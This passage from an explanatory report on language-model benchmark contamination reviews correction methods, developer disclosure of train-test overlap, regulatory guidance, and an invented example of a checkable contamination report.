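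To show that the method removes score inflation without removing ability, researchers would need to test it on a model that had really learned the subject. They could train one copy on medical textbooks and another on the same textbooks plus a leaked medical test. The correction should leave the first copy's score unchanged and lower the second copy's score to match. It may not, because the method trains the model to answer like a reference model that never read the textbooks. Chai and colleagues did check for damage on an unrelated benchmark, where accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points, but that result is weak evidence about whether the method preserves new skill in the subject being tested.

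*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports an audit with the right kind of control, although the audit estimates inflation and does not alter the model's answers. It compares accuracy on original and paraphrased items, then subtracts the same gap for a clean base model. The estimated effect was −1.2 points after fine-tuning on a benchmark's legitimate training set and 18.7 points after fine-tuning on leaked test items. The paraphrased HellaSwag items were harder, and clean models scored about 21 points lower on them, so the subtraction was essential. Only two models received the legitimate training, so the control needs to be repeated on more.

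Users of Chai and colleagues' method would also have to decide how strongly to correct. Raising the limit on the change from 0.001 to 0.01 narrowed the gap between Llama 3's score on leaked MMLU items and the clean model's from 16.5 points to 3.2, but increased the loss on the unrelated benchmark from 4.1 points to 10.2. Without a clean model for comparison, a user can't tell which setting gives the right score.

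## What developers disclose and what a checkable claim needs

Only the developer of a closed model can search its corpus or plant test items in it, so everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 models and found that most developers reported scores on public tests without giving readers any way to tell how much of those tests the model had trained on.

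### Nine models out of thirty

Zhang and colleagues started from a public leaderboard for MMLU and added other prominent developers. For each developer, they took the latest flagship model with published scores on public tests, as of 1 September 2024. They read the papers, technical reports and company websites and searched them for terms such as "contamination", "overlap" and "gram". A model passed if outsiders could inspect its training data, or if its developer had published specific overlap figures and a clear account of the method. Developers whose models failed could object or supply more information.

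Nine models passed. AI2, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode had released their training data. OpenAI (for GPT-4), Meta (Llama 3.1), Alibaba (Qwen2), Apple and the AI company Writer had not released theirs but had published an analysis. Alibaba, Apple and Writer provided some or all of the necessary information only after Zhang and colleagues asked for it, so only six models would have passed without the survey. The other 21 models failed (the paper's text gives 23, but its table lists 21). Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about its method. The remaining 20, including models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Mistral, came with no analysis.

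A developer could pass without a good method or full coverage. OpenAI analysed six of the eight public tests on which it reported GPT-4's scores, and Alibaba analysed eight of 14 for Qwen2. Apple filtered its training data against 12 of 24 tests. Writer ran a search program supplied by Zhang and colleagues on 27 tests and found some overlap with 13 of them, including the few-shot benchmark RAFT.

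Zhang and colleagues want any developer that reports a score on a public test to publish the overlap between the test and its training data, release the training data, or do both. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals. In one of their examples, Anthropic announced a breakthrough on hacking puzzles in 2025, and the research group Transluce then found Claude 3.5 "solving" broken puzzles by producing memorised answers. Since the answer to a broken puzzle can't be worked out, a correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation.

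### Secrecy, lawsuits, cost and the lack of a standard

A developer may regard its corpus as a trade secret. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps the corpus private:

1. Outsiders publish the test items and a search program.
2. The developer runs the program on its training data and publishes the result for each test item.
3. Outsiders combine these results into a figure for the whole test.

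Anyone with access to the model could then calculate its few-shot score on the clean subset, using their own choice of examples. They would still have to trust that the developer had searched all the data.

The procedure also limits the computation needed. The developer searches several terabytes of text only once, which is the most demanding step. Outsiders can then try different thresholds on the published results with very little computation. Writer, a company with far less money than Google, managed the search.

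The legal risk of disclosure is a harder objection to answer. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile, some tests matched passages from news articles, books and songs. A closed developer that reported similar matches would admit that its corpus contained those texts, and a copyright holder could use the admission in court. Publishing only a total for each test would reveal less, but outsiders could not recalculate the results. A developer could instead show the item-level results to an independent auditor in confidence, or remove the matching text before training and report the removal.

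Developers also have no agreed measure of overlap. Alibaba removed a training text if it shared at least 13 tokens with a test item, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, and if these made up at least 60% of the shorter text. Apple looked for shared runs of 4 to 13 tokens and ignored runs common enough to be stock phrases. Liu et al. (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on*, found it hard to choose a single run length, n, for deciding whether a corpus contains a text. They also built training sets that led a model to complete a text word for word, even though no reasonable n would have counted that text as present.

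Zhang and colleagues accept that such figures are hard to compare but would still let each developer start with its own method. Their analogy with confidence intervals is weak here because, unlike a 95% interval, an overlap rate has no agreed meaning, as the widely differing rates for HellaSwag showed. Item-level results would help because outsiders could apply the same threshold to every model. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in a shared procedure, but Zhang and colleagues report that it was not adopted more widely because developers had little incentive to be transparent.

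### Disclosure in 2026

Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the survey, has since published more. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, has a section on contamination that covers SWE-bench and two image tests, CharXiv and MMMU-Pro. According to an independent online summary of the card, Anthropic removed test material from the corpus, used image fingerprints to find copies of test pictures, and had a Claude model compare each software fix with the reference fix and score it for memorisation.

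Such a score is useful, but it measures only how similar two fixes are. A simple bug may have only one natural fix, which a model could write without having memorized it, and a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can write it differently. Most outsiders also could not repeat the check, because Anthropic gave only a limited set of partners access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports results on ArXivMath, a set of research mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of new papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the 49 problems from June 2026, averaged over four attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%. The training data for Mythos 5.1 also run to June 2026. Anthropic writes that they may include some of the abstracts and that it has not checked whether they do.

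The 4.6-point lead equals a little over two problems, so three leaked abstracts could account for all of it. A company that holds the corpus could easily have searched it for 49 abstracts. Anthropic warns readers to be careful with the score, but without a count of the matches they can't judge how careful to be.

Developers of open models have disclosed more. The K2-Horizon team published its match rule and removal counts, and the Olmo 3 team published its training data.

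Many published scores also lack more basic information, such as the prompt template and sampling temperature needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one setting needed to repeat the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score, leaving nothing to compare it with. The study drew mostly on existing databases, and some of the missing settings may appear in the original papers. Still, a few-shot score cannot be repeated without the prompt, whatever the corpus contained.

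### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They fill in a template, issued by the European Commission in July 2025, with the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary is too coarse to show whether the training data contains a particular test. For example, if it lists a code-hosting site, a reader knows that the crawler visited the site but not whether it collected the test's files.

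American guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it had opened a draft of its benchmark-testing practices for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) outlines templates for describing datasets and models, and NIST asked reviewers which parts should be compulsory. A field for overlap between the training data and each reported test would fit well in these templates.

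The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, gives the most detailed international advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guide for third-party evaluators. The guide advises evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark, and to reduce it by keeping questions or answers private. Following this advice may help an evaluator pick a better test, but readers still can't determine whether a particular model trained on a particular public test.

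The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends trying out prompts on one set of items and reporting the score on another. It calls neglecting this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Someone who tries 50 sets of few-shot examples on the test and reports the best score has fitted the prompt to the test, even if the pretraining data contains no test items. The guide suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final score as a starting point. Scoring fewer items makes the result less precise; with a score of 78%, the 95% interval is about 2.6 points either way on 1,000 items and 5.1 points on 250.

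### A report that outsiders can check

A checkable report first states the developer's claim, because the claim determines what evidence is needed. It also gives the version and date of the data used in every training stage, not just pretraining. The developer should fix the rule for matching test items to training data before scoring the model. Otherwise, it can try several rules and publish the most flattering result.

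A developer's report should separate test items whose inputs alone matched the pretraining data from items whose answers matched too, and give a score and an interval for each group. It should also state how many few-shot examples were used, where they came from and how much the score changed between random draws. NIST distinguishes contamination of the training data from a model finding answers during the test, so the report should also state whether the model had internet access.

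The report below is invented. Its model, Heron, must sort a test set of 2,000 customer complaints into five categories. The 95% intervals allow for the choice of test items but not the choice of few-shot examples.

| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With eight labelled examples, Heron sorts about 78% of new complaints from the same source correctly |
| Training data | Web corpus version 2.1, frozen 31 March 2026; fine-tuning data, frozen 30 April; reinforcement learning data, frozen 15 May; all searched |
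| Match rule | Shared runs of 13 or more words cover at least half of the complaint; rule published 20 May, before scoring |
| Items matched | 300 of 2,000 (15%): 240 without their category and 60 with it |
| Accuracy on unmatched items | 78.0% (76 to 80) |
| Accuracy on items matched without their category | 79.0% (73 to 84) |
| Accuracy on items matched with their category | 95.0% (86 to 98) |
| Accuracy on all items | 78.6% (77 to 80) |
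| Few-shot examples | Eight per prompt, from a separate pool of 500 complaints with no matches in the training data |
| Repeated draws | Ten random draws; accuracy on unmatched items ranged from 74% to 81% |
| Accuracy without examples | 71% on unmatched items |
| Test labels | 60 labels were in the web corpus; the developers did not use test labels to choose training data or prompts |
| Practice on the task | 40,000 other labelled complaints in the fine-tuning data |
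| Internet access during the test | None |

These figures allow a reader to put a ceiling on the inflation without knowing how difficult the matched items were. If contamination affects only the matched items, it can't have added more correct answers than the model gave on them:

$$\text{inflation} \le f \times A_{\text{matched}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of items matched and $A_{\text{matched}}$ is the accuracy on them. Heron got 82.2% of the 300 matched items right, so the ceiling on inflation is 0.15 × 82.2, or 12.3 points. If we also assume that seeing a complaint without its category did not help, only the 60 items with answers count, and the ceiling falls to 0.03 × 95, or 2.9 points. The actual inflation is probably much lower. If Heron would have scored 78% on those 60 items without having seen them, inflation is about half a point.

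Most of the reduction in the ceiling in this example therefore comes from separating inputs from answers. If the developer had reported only "15% overlap", the reader would have had only the 12-point ceiling. The ceiling does not cover paraphrases that the match rule missed, or any general skill at the test that the model gained from the leaked items.

The modest claim about new complaints looks sound. A claim that eight labels were enough to teach the task would be unsound, because Heron had been trained on 40,000 labelled complaints and scored 71% with no examples. The overlap figures would not have shown either fact, so the report needs the rows on training for the task and on accuracy without examples.

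To let outsiders recalculate the results, the developer should publish a file that lists each test item, whether its input and answer matched the training data, and what the model answered in each draw. Readers who prefer a stricter matching rule also need the length and coverage of each match. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the training data, a short code that changes if the files change. An auditor who later gets access to the data can then confirm that the files are the same and repeat the search.
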